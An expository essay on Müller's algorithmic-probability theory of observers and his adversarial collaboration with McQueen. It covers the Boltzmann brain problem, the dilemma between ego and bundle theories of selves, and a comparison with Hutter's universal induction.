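If a universe lasts long enough, randomly moving particles will sometimes form a working brain with false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. Suppose a cosmological model predicts 10^90 of these brains in exactly the same state as Bob, who lives on a planet. If Bob considers himself equally likely to be any of them, he should be almost certain that he is a Boltzmann brain. But then his memories of learning physics are probably false, and he has no reason to trust the model that led him to this conclusion. Some cosmologists therefore want to reject any model that predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

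In Müller's theory, Bob can't ask which of these brains he is, because they all represent the same self state and he is that state. He can still ask what he will experience next. Ordinary life on the planet would add one series of bits to his state, while a Boltzmann brain would soon record intense radiation and the start of its own disintegration. P gives the probability of each, and its formula doesn't include the number of copies.

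To show that ordinary life is more likely, Müller considers two rules a program could use to locate a Boltzmann brain. The first is a short rule that searches the universe for anything resembling an observer. It would produce Bob's exact memories only by an extraordinary coincidence, so it gives his present state far less probability than the program for the planet does. The second rule searches for Bob's exact state and is certain to produce it, but must contain a complete description of his memories. If Müller's conjecture about simple states is right, Boltzmann brains found by either rule are probabilistic zombies.

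We can estimate the size of the effect with a third kind of program, which follows the planet up to Bob's present moment and then outputs noise. This program covers every possible burst of noise at once, although each particular burst is very unlikely. It must also encode when to switch, which takes roughly 50 bits if Bob's state has about 10^15 bits, so its weight is about 10^15 times smaller than that of the program for the planet. On this rough estimate, Bob can be very confident that things will continue as usual, even though counting copies would have put the odds against it at 10^90 to one.

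The estimate assumes an ordinary universal machine. Another machine might have a short command for making exactly this switch at this moment, and Bob's chance of chaos would then be high. Müller counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds on every machine, so the theory doesn't guarantee anything about Bob's next minute. It does support a long-run policy of trusting induction and ignoring the number of copies, provided the machine is chosen in advance.

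### McQueen's dilemma about selves

The debate of July 2026 centers on the Boltzmann brain argument. McQueen and Müller call their paper an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to identify exactly where they disagree. Such projects usually end in an experiment, but no experiment could settle this dispute. They agreed instead that the project would succeed if the critic conceded that the theory could answer an objection with new arguments, or if the advocate conceded that the theory needed revision or new concepts.

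McQueen's first objection is that P(y | x) is undefined until we know what undergoes the transition from x to y. The postulate says that "you" will be in another state next. He asks whether this "you" exists in addition to the self states or is made of them, and argues that neither answer works. He takes the two options from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called them the ego theory and the bundle theory.

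On the ego theory, selves are basic things that jump from string to string, and each string is an empty shell until a self arrives. There would then be a definite number of selves, but Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains depended on there being no such number. If a relative's self happened to move into a Boltzmann brain state while you were talking to them, you would be left talking to a body without a self, and you wouldn't notice. If surgeons put the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies, the theory gives each half about a 50% chance of being the patient's future. The self would go to one body and leave the other empty, and no one could tell which body had the self.

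On the bundle theory, a self is a series of mental states connected closely enough to count as one person. McQueen objects that these connections depend on the states being close together in a physical world, and Müller's strings have no location in space or time. Their contents don't provide a suitable connection either. In one self state, you read the next sentence of this page, in another you reread the first sentence, and in a third you throw the page away. All three exist, and each has some chance of following your present state. If we bundled each state with its most probable successor, no self could experience anything improbable, and the patient with the divided brain would have no single successor.

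Müller replies that the theory needs self states but not selves. He treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question without defining "me", much as physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. To show that no copy is empty, he describes a series of duplications. Alice is copied, the two copies see different things, and each is copied again. After n rounds there are 2^n copies, each with its own self state, and if these states are conscious, so are all the copies. P gives the probability that Alice becomes each one, but nothing in the world records which one she became, so an outsider can't find out.

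This reply avoids empty bodies, but it doesn't fully answer McQueen. Suppose one copy wakes in a familiar room and the other in a strange one at each duplication, and P gives these outcomes probabilities of 90% and 10%. After ten rounds there are 1,024 copies. Only 11 of them have woken in a strange room at most once, yet P gives Alice a 74% chance of ending up as one of those 11. Most of the other copies have seen results that count against the theory. Müller says that you are very unlikely to end up as one of them, and compares them to lottery winners who doubt that winning is unlikely. But most lottery players lose, so their shared records confirm the odds. The copies' combined records would instead suggest odds of 50%, and only the private chances, whose meaning is in dispute, favour the 11.

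### What a Boltzmann brain's state contains

McQueen's second objection is to the claim that a Boltzmann brain starts in an ordinary state and then encounters something surprising. The claim seems right if a self state contains only conscious experience, but it has to contain more, because people in dreamless sleep have states from which they are likely to wake. Müller's insect also carries unconscious information about the edge of the table, which makes its fall predictable. McQueen argues that the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain should likewise carry traces of the hot chaos around it, so its disintegration would also be predictable and have a high probability under P. Müller could leave these traces out of the state, but McQueen thinks this rule would be made up to solve the problem. For all you know, your own state may contain such traces.

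Müller answers that two parts of a highly disordered system contain almost no information about each other. Of all the brains that happen to form in a given state x, nearly all are therefore almost independent of their surroundings, in both their conscious and unconscious parts. Nothing in x helps to predict the radiation, so the shortest way to describe what comes next is to list it bit by bit. A brain on a planet has interacted with its surroundings for a long time, which makes its future much easier to predict from its state.

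Müller accepts the rest of McQueen's reasoning. If the unconscious part of a state did contain information about surrounding chaos, P would give chaos a high probability, and someone who knew only the conscious part would wrongly expect ordinary experience to continue. He calls these deceiving self states and compares them to a brain in a vat whose simulated life is about to end. His theory allows for them and doesn't claim that they are rare. His argument shows that the number of Boltzmann brains gives you no reason to think you are in such a state, but it doesn't show how confident you should be that you aren't.

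### What each side conceded

McQueen and Müller judge the collaboration a success and describe both objections as valid. Only Müller's concessions are recorded. He agrees that he has to explain the meaning of P more fully, and that the comparison with quantum theory gives him only limited help, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment many times and compare the results with the predicted probabilities, but in general nobody can do this with private chances. He also agrees that people know only part of their self state, and that his published work had said too little about how they should form expectations from that part. He doesn't concede that either postulate has to change.

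McQueen doesn't explicitly withdraw either objection, and the paper leaves readers to decide whether the answers succeed. Müller's answer about the number of Boltzmann brains seems good if we accept his meaning of P. The dilemma about selves is more serious because it concerns that meaning.

Critics had also mistakenly complained that if the most predictable future is the most likely one, everyone's life should be boring. Müller replies that simple rules can produce very surprising results, as in cellular automata such as Rule 30. A universal predictor may predict an event that surprises the person it happens to.

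### The same mathematics with and without a world

Müller's W and pointer have the same roles as the two programs in Hutter's complete theory, and he uses Hutter's term, observer localization, for the pointer to Bob. But Hutter assumes an objective world with the observer inside it, whereas for Müller, W and the pointer only summarise how the observer's chances behave once they have converged.

| Question | Hutter | Müller |
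|---|---|---|
| What produces the stream? | A computable world | Nothing; its chances are basic |
| What does the pointer give? | The observer's actual location | A place that represents the observer |
| Why do two observers agree? | They live in the same world | Their chances converge, under certain conditions |
| Is there a teapot in the locked cupboard? | Yes or no, even if no one can tell | Neither, if it never affects any observer's chances |

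The convergence theorem guarantees less in Müller's theory than in Hutter's because the two theories make different assumptions. Hutter assumes a computable source, so M's forecasts converge with probability one. Müller's theory guarantees only that the observer's chance of ever settling into a given world W is at least 2^(−K(μ_W)).

The simplicity of the laws of nature doesn't favour either theory. Müller presents it as a consequence of his postulates and as something ordinary physics only assumes, but Hutter's proof of Ockham's razor also yields a preference for simple laws, without giving up the objective world. Observing through a camera couldn't distinguish the theories either, because both would use the same forecasts for its next frame. They disagree about what people will experience only in cases such as the patient's. Hutter's theory can describe the hospital, the scanner and the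 computer, and provide one pointer to the patient's body and another to the simulation, but it doesn't specify which pointer the patient should follow after the scan. In Müller's theory, the answer depends on which continuation of the patient's self state has the higher algorithmic probability, although no one can compute it.
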